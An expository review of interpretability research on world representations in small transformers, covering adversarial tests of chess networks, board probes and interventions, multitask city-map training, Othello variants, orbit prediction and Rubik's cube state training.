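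More data made the board easier to read from the network and the network harder to defeat, whether the training games were random or purposeful. This is better evidence for the explanation that there were too few games than a comparison between Othello and chess is. A network can make legal moves 99.9% of the time and still fail in nearly every game against a determined opponent.

The networks trained on large sets of human and engine games look much sounder than the one trained on 10 million random games. That seems to contradict the advantage that random data had in Othello and Manhattan.

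Part of the gap comes from the scoring. Against random moves, the random-data network's games lasted 106.5 moves on average, which gave it about twice as many chances to fail as the Lichess network, whose games lasted 50.4. The Lichess network has learned to play well and probably wins quickly. Per 100 moves, the failure rate is about 0.6 for the random-data network and 0.2 for the Lichess network, so the difference is threefold instead of sixfold. The scoring also counts wrong endings as failures. Under the original attack, the random-data network failed in 97.2% of games, and about half of those failures were false signals that the game had ended.

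### Starting from random positions

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the Lichess network looked sound because its moves kept leading to familiar positions. So they started games with random legal moves instead of an opening from its training data. The original attack succeeded in about 38% of games from familiar openings. Its success rate rose to 66.7% after 20 random moves, 78.5% after 40 and 86.4% after 60. Even an opponent that moved at random now caused a failure in 49.5% of games, up from 10.7%.

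The way the network chooses moves helps explain why it had seemed so reliable. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves. A network that imitates random play should give each one a probability of about 3%, so an illegal move needs only 4% to be chosen. If human players choose one move 40% of the time, a network that imitates them will choose an illegal move only if it gives that move more than 40%. A network trained on human games can therefore model the rules rather poorly and still nearly always choose a legal move.

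Two other results fit this explanation. When the researchers let the Lichess network choose each token from its four most likely options, the original attack's success rose from about 38% to 65.4%, even from familiar openings. And when they trained on the same Lichess games but gave equal probability to all legal tokens, the legal-move rate rose to 99.98%, yet the strong attack succeeded in 95.1% of games instead of 48.1%. (Those games also lasted longer, and many of the networks became unreliable after 150 moves, the longest game in their training data.)

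The results with random openings show that the Lichess network's apparent advantage depends on familiar positions, although the random-data network still failed more often. Balogh and Jelasity also compared the moves to which each network gives at least 1% probability with the full list of legal moves, and the networks trained on random games came closer to matching that list. So random games seem to teach a network more about the full range of legal moves, while human games make it easier to pick a single legal move.

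A random opening can also change the skill level the network imitates. After 20 random moves, Karvonen's larger network won only 16.7% of its games against the weakest level of Stockfish, compared with 69.6% from the normal starting position. A probe for player skill classified 99.4% of such openings as played by weak players. Adding a "high skill" direction to the activations raised the win rate to 43.2%, so the network still had much of its ability. Weak players do make legal moves, though, so imitating them can't fully explain the rule violations.

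Some of the difficulty may come from having to work out the board from a list of moves. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network that receives the current board directly. They removed every training position with more pieces of one type than a player starts with, such as three white queens. The network's moves were still legal in 97.2% of such positions, and in 90.2% of artificial positions with up to 15 white knights.

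So a network that doesn't have to track the board can apply the rules well in strange positions. The comparison is loose, because Mészáros and colleagues tested single moves and had no opponent searching for errors. A network that gets 97.2% of moves right would get through 40 moves without a mistake only about a third of the time.

### Does the network use the board that a probe reads?

Balogh and Jelasity also challenge the usual reading of board probes. They conclude that in most of their networks, the board a probe finds has no causal role in predicting the next move.

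Their first evidence comes from another opponent, which plays whatever legal move makes the probe misread the board most badly. It confused the probe but caused fewer failures than an opponent that moved at random. It caused failures in 54.1% of games against the network trained on 10 million random games, compared with 67.3% for random moves, and in about 6% of games against the Lichess network, compared with 10.7%. Only 19% of the illegal moves that the Lichess network made would have been legal on the board that the probe read.

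The researchers then looked at the activations *x* in the last layer. They calculated the direction in which *x* would have to change to affect the probe's error, and the direction that would affect the error in predicting the next move:

g_board = ∂L_board/∂x,  g_move = ∂L_move/∂x

If both depended on the same information, these directions should overlap. Across the 24 networks, their average cosine similarity was between 0 and 0.034, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.04, positive or negative.

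For ordinary next-token prediction, however, the similarity could be low even if the network used the board. The gradient g_move depends on p − y, the difference between the predicted probabilities and the move the player chose. When the predictions match how often players make each move, these differences cancel out over many games, so g_move has no consistent direction to compare. This problem doesn't arise for the networks trained on the full set of legal tokens, but their similarity was also low, at most 0.025.

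Intervention experiments support the opposite conclusion. In 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the activations, leaving the game record unchanged. The edit raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on the board without that piece from about 41% to 92%. It was somewhat crude, since it also blurred the network's representation of other pieces.

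The position edits in *World Modeling in Transformers* give a similar result. The taxi network chose the right move in 93.0% of 200 test cases with the edits, 8.0% when the edits used random intersections, and 0% without any edit.

Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, while the successful edits were made in earlier layers. Karvonen also edited a smaller, eight-layer network one layer at a time. After an edit to layer 1, only 7.7% of the network's moves were legal on the altered board. The share peaked at 85.5% for layer 5, then fell to 42.5% for layer 8, the last.

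Editing the last layer gives 42.5%, hardly better than the 41.0% that this network scored with no edit. Testing only that layer would have suggested that the board doesn't matter, although editing layer 5 shows that it does. By the last layer, the network has only one weighted sum left to compute before its output, which isn't enough to turn a board into a list of legal moves. It must have done most of that work already, so whatever remains of the board may no longer affect the prediction.

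The choice of labels may matter too. Balogh and Jelasity trained their probes to read "white" and "black", whereas chess networks, like Othello-GPT, seem to represent "mine" and "yours". In Karvonen's first experiments, a linear probe got only 86% of squares right with the colour labels. The probe on the 16-million-game network in the later study got 97.0%, so it could still read the board with those labels. But a probe can predict the board well from a direction that the network doesn't use. In the taxi network, edits along a probe's directions worked at most 59.0% of the time, compared with 93.0% for directions obtained by averaging activations.

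Finally, a network can make an illegal move even when it has the right board. The most common kinds of error that Balogh and Jelasity found included moving a piece that was blocked or unable to stop a check, and jumping over other pieces. A network could make these mistakes with every piece in the right place if it applied the rules badly, which would weaken the link between the probe's errors and illegal moves.

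On balance, the interventions are stronger evidence, because they test how changing the representation affects the output. They show that the board representation in the middle layers of Karvonen's networks affects the moves those networks make. The last-layer results show that a readable board doesn't guarantee legal moves. The clearest examples are some of the networks with jointly trained probes, which had an almost perfectly readable board in the last layer but were hardly any sounder. Editing the middle layers of the 24 networks would be the most direct way to find out what their board representations do.

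### More games, more positions or a more familiar test?

"More data" can mean more sequences or more distinct states, and the two don't always increase together. The noisy shortest-path dataset for Manhattan has about ten times as many routes as the plain one, yet the network trained on it learned a map that was little or no better. Most of the extra routes probably added little because they still headed efficiently towards their destinations. In chess, a new game almost always reaches new positions within a few turns, so collecting more human games also covers more positions. This may be why quantity helped so much more in chess.

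The number of distinct positions still doesn't determine how well a network will do on a particular test. The 10 million random games and the 16 million Lichess games contain similar numbers of moves, and the networks trained on them both made legal moves about 99.9% of the time, but each was tested on its own kind of game. How closely the test resembles the training data can matter more than the number of moves or distinct positions. For example, the Lichess network failed in 38% of games that began one way and 86% of games that began another way, with no other difference between the tests.

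Networks can recover the board less accurately in unfamiliar positions even when every individual move is familiar. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) confirmed that every type of move in their random test games (defined by start square, destination and any promotion) also occurs in their 10 million human games. Their largest networks, trained directly on the correct board, still recovered the complete game state in only 96.6% to 99.0% of positions from random games, compared with at least 99.95% of positions from human games of the same length.

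Networks given larger datasets also trained for longer. Balogh and Jelasity went through every dataset three times, so the network with 10 million random games processed 20 times as many moves as the one with 500,000. Some of the improvement could come from the additional training steps. Toshniwal and colleagues reduced this problem by allowing up to ten passes and stopping early if predictions on unseen games began to get worse, so their gains from 15,000 to 200,000 games are less likely to come from longer training alone.

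## Does training on several tasks improve the representation of one world?

Training on several tasks makes a world representation more regular and more similar across networks, and it can make a hard task learnable. It doesn't always make the representation more accurate or easier to update.

A task here means a kind of question about the world, such as how far apart two cities are or which direction leads from one to the other. These two tasks depend on the same map. Adding more games to chess or Othello data varies the sequences but doesn't add tasks, because a new game may reach new positions but the network still only has to predict the next move.

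### Seven questions about one map

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) used the positions of 5,075 real cities on a flat map as the world. Each city had a random code that gave no hint of its location. Park wrote seven kinds of question about the cities and trained small six-layer networks to predict the text of the questions and answers one character at a time. The networks never received coordinates.

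One line of the training data is

`dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769`

The unit is a tenth of a degree, so these cities are 76.9 degrees apart on the flat map. After the equals sign, the network has to predict 7, then 6, then 9. On its own, this line places city 4879 on a circle around city 0865. The distance to a second known city narrows this to two points, and the distance to a third, not in line with the first two, leaves a single point. A million such lines are enough to fix where the cities lie relative to each other. There are about 12.9 million pairs of cities, so a network that only memorised its training lines could not answer most questions.

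Each task still leaves some property of the map undetermined. Rotating the whole map changes neither distances nor angles, and enlarging it doesn't change angles either.

| Task | Answer | Changes to the whole map that leave every answer the same |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between two cities | Number | Rotating, mirroring |
| Perimeter of a shape with cities as corners | Number | Rotating, mirroring |
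| Angle formed by three cities | 0 to 180 degrees | Rotating, mirroring, resizing |
| Area of a triangle of cities | Number | Rotating, mirroring, stretching one way while shrinking the other to match |
| Compass direction from one city to another | One of eight | Resizing |
| Whether a city lies inside the outline of several others | True or false | Rotating, mirroring, resizing, stretching |
| Whether two lines between cities cross | True or false | Rotating, mirroring, resizing, stretching |

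Park first trained separate networks on each task. Training on any single task except crossing lines was eventually enough for a linear probe to recover the cities' coordinates with an R² close to 1.

But the representations had very different shapes. Training on distances arranged the cities in long threads, angles produced a sheet, compass directions produced separate clusters, and the inside-or-outside task produced a diffuse cloud. (These shapes hardly changed after about the first 15% of training.)

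### Comparing the shapes of two representations

To compare networks, Park used centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Let X be a table of one network's activations with one row per city, and Y the same table for another network. After subtracting the average row from each table, the tables K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ show how similar every pair of cities is within each network. The score is

CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · √Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

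It is 1 when the two networks have the same pattern of similarities, up to an overall scale, and 0 when their activations are uncorrelated.

For example, suppose a network places three cities on a line at −1, 0 and 1. Its CKA with a network that places them at −2, 0 and 2, or at 1, 0 and −1, is 1. If the other network swaps the last two cities and places them at −1, 1 and 0, the top of the fraction is 1 and the bottom is 2 × 2, so the CKA is 0.25.

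Rotating, mirroring or resizing a whole representation doesn't change its CKA, but stretching it in one direction does. A linear probe can undo the stretching. This is one reason two networks can both have an R² near 1 and still get a low CKA.

CKA between networks trained on different single tasks was as low as 0.48, even excluding the crossing task. Park then trained networks on two or three tasks each and compared pairs that shared no task, such as one trained on distance and area and another on perimeter and inside-or-outside. Their CKA averaged about 0.85 in the last three layers and differed little between two tasks and three. Networks trained on the same two tasks from different random starting points also became more alike, with CKA of at least 0.89.

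When Park trained a network on all seven tasks, the world map appeared in the directions along which its activations varied most. Finding those directions does not require the true coordinates, whereas training a probe does.

The crossing task improved most clearly. A network trained on it alone stayed near chance accuracy and never developed a readable map, but networks learned it when they were also trained on any one of the other tasks. Park suggests that the other task supplies the coordinates that crossing needs. The crossing task's true-or-false answers can't fully explain the difficulty, because the inside-or-outside task also has true-or-false answers and networks learned it alone.

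Park concludes that the variety of tasks, and not just the quantity of data, drives the convergence. The experiment doesn't fully separate the two. Every network processed 42 million lines, but each task came with a million distinct lines, so a single-task network trained on one million lines 42 times, while a two-task network trained on two million lines 21 times. Training single-task networks on two million distinct lines would show how much the number of distinct lines matters.

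CKA can also be too high. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that unrelated representations get a positive score, roughly the number of activations divided by the number of examples. Park used 256 activations for each of about 4,500 cities, so unrelated representations would score about 0.06, far too little to explain 0.85.

### Why might different tasks lead to the same map?

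Park was testing an idea from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* by Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024). They argue that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes and even on different media are converging on a shared model of reality. One of their explanations, the Multitask Scaling Hypothesis, is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer possible solutions.

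Adding a task can never enlarge the set of representations that solve all the tasks, because any representation that works for both distance and compass questions also works for distance questions alone. But the remaining set may still be large, and training may not find similar solutions within it. A network could even keep a separate map for each task.

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) prove in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* that, under some conditions, a network that performs several tasks must represent the world state. Their network receives noisy readings of a hidden point in a D-dimensional space. Straight boundaries divide the space, and for each boundary the network has to give the probability that the point lies on a particular side. If these probabilities are the best possible and at least D boundaries run in sufficiently different directions, the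 network's internal state must contain the best available estimate of the point.

On a flat map, a probability of 50% means that the estimated point is on the boundary, and 90% means that it is some distance to one side. Each answer therefore gives a distance from a line, and the distances from two lines that aren't parallel determine the point. This requires noise, because without it every answer would be 0% or 100%, which gives the side but not the distance. If the errors in a network's answers are independent, the error in the estimate shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of tasks.

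The theorem doesn't apply directly to Park's networks, because they answer one question at a time and their data has no noise. But it shows how tasks that seem unrelated can all depend on the same few coordinates.

Park's results support the idea that more tasks bring representations closer together, but they leave most of the wider hypothesis untested. All the networks had the same architecture and read the same city codes in the same format, so the experiment can't show whether different architectures converge, or whether networks trained on text converge with networks trained on images. Park also didn't test Huh and colleagues' suggestion that larger networks converge because they can reach better solutions and favour simple ones.

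The evidence for convergence between text and images depends on the measure. Gröger and colleagues found that the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models, which compares their overall geometry, fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after they corrected for chance. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 when they measured whether two networks give each item the same nearest neighbours. More capable language models therefore seem to share more nearest neighbours with vision models, but there is little sign that their overall geometry converges. Huh and colleagues relied mainly on a nearest-neighbour measure, and the alignment they found between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1.

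### Numbers and permutations

A map needs only two coordinates per city, so it may be unusually easy for different networks to represent it in the same way. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried worlds with more to represent. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in most of these experiments, on 1 to 16 tasks about whole numbers or about permutations, which are reorderings of a list. They kept the number of training steps the same, then tested whether linear probes could read out properties the networks had never had to compute.

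For whole numbers, the average R² rose from 0.200 with one task to 0.371 with 16 tasks. For permutations, it rose from 0.207 with one to 0.308 with eight, then fell slightly to 0.301 with 16. An untrained network scored 0.215 on permutations, so training on a single task added nothing that these probes could detect. A simpler type of network showed no similar improvement on whole numbers.

The representations also converged much less than Park's. Networks trained on separate sets of four permutation tasks had an average CKA of 0.27 to 0.36. One possible reason is that four properties reveal little about the order of up to 30 items, whereas two or three of Park's tasks can largely determine a flat map. Meng and colleagues also trained each network for much less time, on about 1.3 million examples compared with Park's 42 million.

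Adding tasks can lower accuracy when the training budget is fixed, because each task gets fewer examples. The whole-number network's accuracy at addition fell from 86.0% with eight tasks to 34.6% with 16.

The choice of tasks also mattered. After Meng and colleagues trained a network on eight tasks, it could learn to subtract one from a number with 72.2% accuracy from 20 examples. When they left the task of adding one out of the training, accuracy fell to 16.6%.

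### Adding new cities to the map

Park also tested whether a network with a good map can extend it. He took the network trained on all seven tasks and trained it further (fine-tuned it) on data that mentioned Atlantis, a set of 100 invented cities in the Atlantic Ocean. In the first tests, almost all of this data came from a single task. If all seven tasks use one map, a network that learns the new cities' locations from one task should be able to use them in the others.

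Training the network on angle questions about the new Atlantis cities worked fairly well, and it improved on every kind of question about them. When trained on distance questions instead, it learned to give distances to those cities but did no better on the other tasks.

Park then fine-tuned on every pair of tasks, expecting each pair to do as well as the better of its two tasks alone. Pairs that included distance often did worse, so the distance questions seemed to interfere with what the network learned from the other task. A probe trained on ordinary cities also misplaced the Atlantis cities nearly ten times as far when the fine-tuning data included distances.

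A network that had the Atlantis cities in its training data from the start placed them correctly, so the location of Atlantis didn't cause the interference. A network with about four times as many parameters showed the same interference.

Distance was also the task whose single-task representation was least like the others. Park calls such tasks "divergent" and suggests that fine-tuning on them stores new cities in directions outside the shared map. CKA could easily be high despite such directions, because it gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most (*Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, 2023). But only one of the seven tasks was clearly divergent, and the experiment doesn't show what made it so.

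Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found that even networks trained on the same seven tasks can differ greatly in how useful their maps are. They trained 278 networks, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the data, and the final training losses were all within 5% of each other.

The researchers then fine-tuned each network on a new task, finding the signed angle between two lines that each join two cities. Each training example used cities from only the Americas or only the rest of the world, while the test examples combined the two. Test accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 networks reached 30%. Most of the others had learned the new task well within each region.

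In another version of the experiment, Yang and Park added the true coordinates to the network's activations throughout training. Test accuracy rose from 17% to 90%, while adding scrambled coordinates left it at 17%. So most of the networks seem to have failed because their maps were inadequate, and training on seven tasks had not guaranteed a map that could support an eighth.

The representation also depends on whether the tasks connect all parts of the world. When no question in the original training data combined a city in the Americas with one elsewhere, the networks formed two separate maps. Fine-tuning on all seven tasks, with questions that combined the two regions, didn't join the maps, and test accuracy on the new task stayed around 11%.

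### Several rule sets on one board

In Park's world, the questions vary while the map stays the same. *MetaOthello* keeps the Othello board and varies the rules or the notation. The experimenters trained eight-layer networks either on 20 million random games of one kind or on 40 million games split equally between two kinds. Besides standard Othello, they used three variants:

- **NoMidFlip:** only the two outermost discs in a trapped line change colour.
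- **DelFlank:** players may move next to any of their own discs, and trapped discs leave the board. The starting position is also different.
- **Iago:** the rules are standard, but the tokens for the squares are scrambled.

Training a network on a second game did not improve its predictions for the first. On the scale used, 1 means a perfect match with the true probabilities and 0 means guessing evenly among all moves. Networks trained on one game scored between 0.988 and 0.997, and mixed networks scored about half a percent lower. The board was also slightly harder to read with a probe in the mixed networks, even though they had seen as many games of each kind as the single-game networks. However, scores this high left little room for improvement.

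The mixed networks did largely share one board representation between games. For standard Othello and NoMidFlip, the probe directions for the same square and label had a cosine similarity of about 0.95. For standard Othello and DelFlank it was 0.67, rising above 0.90 after the experimenters rotated one set of directions to fit the other as well as possible. (Randomly shuffled directions reach about 0.68 after the same fitting.)

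Interventions give stronger evidence that the two games share a representation. When the experimenters edited the network's representation of the board in one game, directions from a probe trained on the other game changed the network's predictions nearly as effectively as directions from the game's own probe.

The network learned the same representation of the board for Iago as for standard Othello, but in a different orientation. The directions for the two games had a similarity of 0.03 before rotation and 0.98 after it. When the experimenters applied a single rotation to the activations for a standard game, the network predicted the matching Iago moves almost perfectly, as long as the rotation came before the last layer.

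This may explain an earlier result that seemed to show the opposite. In *mOthello*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) trained networks on standard Othello written in two vocabularies. A probe trained on one vocabulary read the board from the other with only 53% accuracy, about the same as always guessing "empty". When the vocabularies shared two tokens, accuracy rose to 97%. Hua and colleagues concluded that the network doesn't form a common representation without shared tokens. But they didn't try rotating the activations, so their networks may have had matching boards in different orientations, as the Iago network did.

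A network that represented the board similarly in two vocabularies still didn't transfer what it learned from one to the other. When Hua and colleagues fine-tuned such a network on more varied games written in one vocabulary, its predictions in the other did not improve. The learning did transfer when they trained the network to predict moves in a single output vocabulary, whichever vocabulary the game was written in.

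Two games are harder to represent with one board when their rules for flipping discs differ. If a move traps three discs in a line, all three change colour in standard Othello, but the middle one stays the same in NoMidFlip. The same sequence of moves can therefore be legal in both games but lead to different boards.

The mixed network handles this by estimating which game is being played, mainly in its fourth and fifth layers. The experimenters edited that estimate and measured how the network divided probability among moves legal in only one of the two games. Standard Othello moves received 48% of that probability without an edit, 68% after an edit towards standard Othello, and 1% after an edit towards NoMidFlip.

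The network doesn't always keep track of both boards. DelFlank allows so many more moves that, after about 12 moves, almost none of its 20 million random games would also be legal in standard Othello. When the experimenters gave the network longer sequences that were legal in both games, a probe could read the standard board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%. In training, the network had almost never needed to track both boards for that long.

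## When more data is not enough, what else helps?

Changing the form of a network's input, or giving it something extra to predict, can improve its world representation when more data does little. The benefit depends on the world and on the change. Networks that also predicted their own next internal state learned the streets of Manhattan better. Networks that predicted cube states solved more Rubik's cubes, but predicting the board barely helped networks trained on chess.

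### Accurate orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter network on simulated solar systems. Each sequence lists the positions of a star and up to ten planets at regular intervals, and the network predicts the next ones. After 25 passes through 20 billion tokens, it predicted orbits in unseen systems with an R² above 0.9999.

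There are at least two ways to predict an orbit. Johannes Kepler described planets as moving along ellipses, so a network could fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue the curve. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force between star and planet:

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In Newton's account, the world state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. This state also determines many other quantities, so a network that relies on it should be able to learn new tasks about those quantities from a few examples.

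To test this, Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets of 100 examples each, in which the answer was a simple function of the Newtonian state. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each dataset and compared the copies' predictions for new inputs. Many functions fit 100 examples, so the predictions depend on the network's default tendencies, called its inductive bias. If those tendencies are based on the Newtonian state, inputs with similar states should get similar predictions. Instead, the copies often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

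The network also failed to learn force. The researchers fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of systems, then ran a symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of predictions and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers gave the true state to a simple predictor, the same search found Newton's law every time.

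That comparison is somewhat unfair, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network could hardly infer it from the positions. The researchers partly allowed for this by including two force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose movements reveal the ratio of their masses. That network still produced a wrong law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, so missing information about mass can't fully explain the failure.

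A network can score low on this kind of test and still have learned something useful about the state. Vafa and colleagues ran a version on Othello, giving each board a random label. A transformer trained on Othello games was no better than an untrained one at treating identical boards alike, and worse at telling different boards apart. But when they fine-tuned both to judge which player had more discs, the trained network was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. Random labels may penalise a network for a sensible tendency to give similar boards similar answers.

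The trained Othello network was especially likely to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. This fits its training, since telling those boards apart does little to help it predict the very next token.

### Changing how the network sees space and time

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit network failed because of assumptions built into its design. They changed three of these assumptions in turn, mostly using simpler data with one planet and a star of fixed mass.

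Liu and colleagues began with how the network receives positions. In the original experiment, each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, and each bin had its own token. Nothing in the tokens indicates that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501, so the network has to learn the order of the bins from the data. When they probed the original network's token representations for the true coordinates, they got an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, a network can't work out the distances it needs to work out the force.

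To see what would improve the map, the researchers trained small networks on simple waves, varying the number of training tokens D and the number of bins V. The results closely fit

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the data cuts the error in the map by about 55%, while doubling the number of bins makes the error 2.5 times as large. A network with twice as many bins therefore needs about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. But with 7,000 bins, the map improved much more slowly as the data approached 100 million tokens, whereas cutting the number of bins to 128 improved it greatly. Too few bins make predictions coarse, so Liu and colleagues also tried removing the bins and giving the network the coordinates as plain numbers.

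This caused a different problem. When a network continues an orbit from its own predictions, small errors grow, and the predicted planet often fell into the star or flew off into space. Bins limit this growth by forcing each prediction to one of a fixed set of values. The researchers instead added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to continue from slightly wrong ones. A moderate amount worked best (a standard deviation of 0.1, for orbits with a semi-major axis of 0.5 to 2).

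With well-chosen noise, plain coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every dataset size tested. Without noise, plain coordinates could do worse than bins on large datasets, which may be why Vafa and colleagues found that bins worked better.

These two changes made the predictions more accurate, but the network still didn't represent force precisely. So Liu and colleagues reduced the number of past positions it could see from 100 to two. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give the next position approximately as

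r(next) ≈ 2·r(now) − r(previous) + a·Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the star. The acceleration *a* is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that is given only two positions has too little history to fit an ellipse, so training should favour computing the pull of gravity instead.

The table shows how well linear probes could read each kind of quantity from the networks, as approximate R² values.

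| | Sees 2 positions | Sees 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Size, shape and orientation of the ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |

So the network with the longer history had learned an accurate world representation, but one based on Kepler's laws rather than Newton's. It also predicted future positions more accurately than the Newtonian network, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Improving its predictions therefore wouldn't have led it to learn Newton's laws.

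Liu and colleagues used linear probes, which can show that the networks contain these quantities but not that the networks use them. They also didn't test whether the Newtonian network would learn new tasks about force more easily, though the original complaint was about learning such tasks.

The last change is also hard to apply elsewhere, because an experimenter who shortens a network's history has to know in advance that recent inputs determine the state. Two positions are enough here only because every star in the simplified data has the same mass. In the original data the star's mass varies, so a network would need at least a third position to infer how strongly the star pulls. In Othello, a network could infer almost nothing about the board from the last two moves.

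### Predicting the next internal state

In worlds like Othello or a taxi route, a network needs the whole history to work out the state. An ordinary transformer can look back at any earlier token, so it has little need to keep an up-to-date summary. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* describes a training method that encourages it to keep one.

During training, a small extra network receives the main network's final activations hₜ and the next token xₜ₊₁. From these it predicts what the main network's activations will be one step later:

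ĥₜ₊₁ = hₜ + f(hₜ, xₜ₊₁)

The training loss then has three parts:

L = L_token + λ₁ · L_state + λ₂ · L_match

L_token is the usual next-token loss. L_state measures how far the predicted activations are from the real ones, and L_match measures how much the token predictions made from the two sets of activations differ. For a taxi, the method predicts the activations at the next intersection from those at the current one and the move "N". It never supplies the taxi's true position, so any map that forms is still emergent.

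The main network could make this task easy by producing nearly identical activations everywhere. To discourage this, training moves the prediction towards the real activations but never moves the activations towards the prediction. The next-token loss also requires activations that carry useful information.

The researchers prove that if the network predicts both the next token and the next activations exactly, its current activations, hₜ, must contain everything from the past that helps to predict the rest of the sequence. This is because hₜ is enough to predict the next token, and together with that token it determines hₜ₊₁, which is enough to predict the token after that, and so on to the end. Next-token prediction alone doesn't guarantee this, because the network can leave information in earlier tokens and retrieve it later. The theorem assumes perfect training, and it doesn't show that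 a probe could easily read the representation.

The researchers compared four training objectives on random walks through Manhattan. Two train the network to predict several future tokens. In the "separate" version, the network predicts each token from the current activations alone, while in the "joint" version it also receives the true tokens in between. "Effective dimensions" estimates how many independent directions the activations use.

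| | Next token only | Several future tokens, separate | Several future tokens, joint | Next internal state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid routes between new pairs of intersections | 97.0% | 98.1% | 97.1% | 98.7% |
| Compression score | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Valid routes despite random detours | 85% | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| Effective dimensions | 160 | 58 | 216 | 53 |

Predicting several tokens separately helped with detours as much as predicting the internal state did, but predicting the tokens jointly helped little. Looking further ahead may therefore explain part of the benefit, though it isn't always enough. Predicting the internal state was the only method that improved the compression score.

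*World Modeling in Transformers* examines the map more directly, by probing two random-walk networks of the same size for the intersection that each move leads to. The probes were right 81.9% of the time with ordinary training and 94.8% with next-state prediction. This improvement is expected, because the street determines where a move leads, and so what the next internal state should be.

Most other measurements hardly changed. The share of intersections that the researchers could decode reliably rose from 99.7% to 99.9%, while the share where most position edits worked fell from 88.5% to 87.1%. On the harder detour test, which used the least likely legal moves, success rose by only one percentage point. Switching from noisy shortest paths to random walks had changed the street score far more.

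The method has helped little with web text so far. In networks with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, average accuracy on a set of language benchmarks rose from 58.8% to at most 59.2%, and next-token prediction became slightly worse.

### Teaching the state of a Rubik's cube

A more direct approach is to train a network to report the true state. The resulting representation is not emergent, but such experiments can show whether a better representation is useful.

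In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) trained networks to solve 2×2×2 and 3×3×3 Rubik's cubes. Each network receives the colours of a scrambled cube and predicts the moves of a shortest solution. It isn't given the cube's state after each move, so it has to compute that state itself.

One group of networks learned only to predict moves. A second first learned to predict the colour of every square after random moves, then trained on solutions. A third learned to predict moves and colours together. On both cubes, probes read the state more accurately from the networks that had learned to predict colours.

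Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the networks used this information. They edited the activations to replace one cube with another that was equally far from being solved but shared no good next move with it. Networks trained on colours were more likely to choose a good move for the new cube, so their moves depended more on the represented state.

Finally, the researchers trained the networks with reinforcement learning. Each network attempted the same cube several times, and training reinforced the attempts that solved it. The table shows the share of 3×3×3 cubes that each network solved using at most three more moves than necessary.

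| | Half of the solutions | All of the solutions | Half, then reinforcement learning on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 14.7% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Colours first, then moves | 23.5% | 24.2% | 27.9% |
| Colours and moves together | 25.7% | 26.8% | 29.6% |

State training helped far more than doubling the number of solutions did. Reinforcement learning added 2.2 points for the moves-only networks and about 4 points for the others, so the others had most of their advantage before reinforcement learning began.

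To study this link more closely, Gupta and colleagues trained 41 networks per cube that differed only in how much they had been trained to predict colours. The correlation between a network's probe accuracy and its gain from reinforcement learning was 0.80 for the small cube and 0.35 for the large one. Without the seven networks with the lowest probe accuracy, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.84. It is reasonable to exclude those networks because on the small cube, for example, they solved almost nothing, which left reinforcement learning with almost no successes to reinforce. Even so, the average gain on the large cube varied only between about 5 and 6 points. The networks with better representations had also trained for longer on more data, which could have helped in other ways.

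Fixing the total amount of data gives a fairer test, since any data used for colours is then unavailable for learning solutions. With five passes through the data, performance on both cubes was best when about an eighth of the data was used for colours. Beyond that, the loss of solution data outweighed the benefit. When training was shorter, a larger share for colours worked better.

### Why did predicting the board help so little in chess?

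Balogh and Jelasity also trained networks to predict the board state and the next move together, but this barely improved their chess networks. Among networks trained on 10 million random games, the original attack caused a failure in 97.2% of games when training did not include board-state prediction and 97.6% when it did.

The board task helped somewhat in unfamiliar positions. After 60 random opening moves, it reduced the Lichess network's failure rate from 86.4% to 79.7% against the attack and from 49.5% to 34.3% against an opponent that moved at random.

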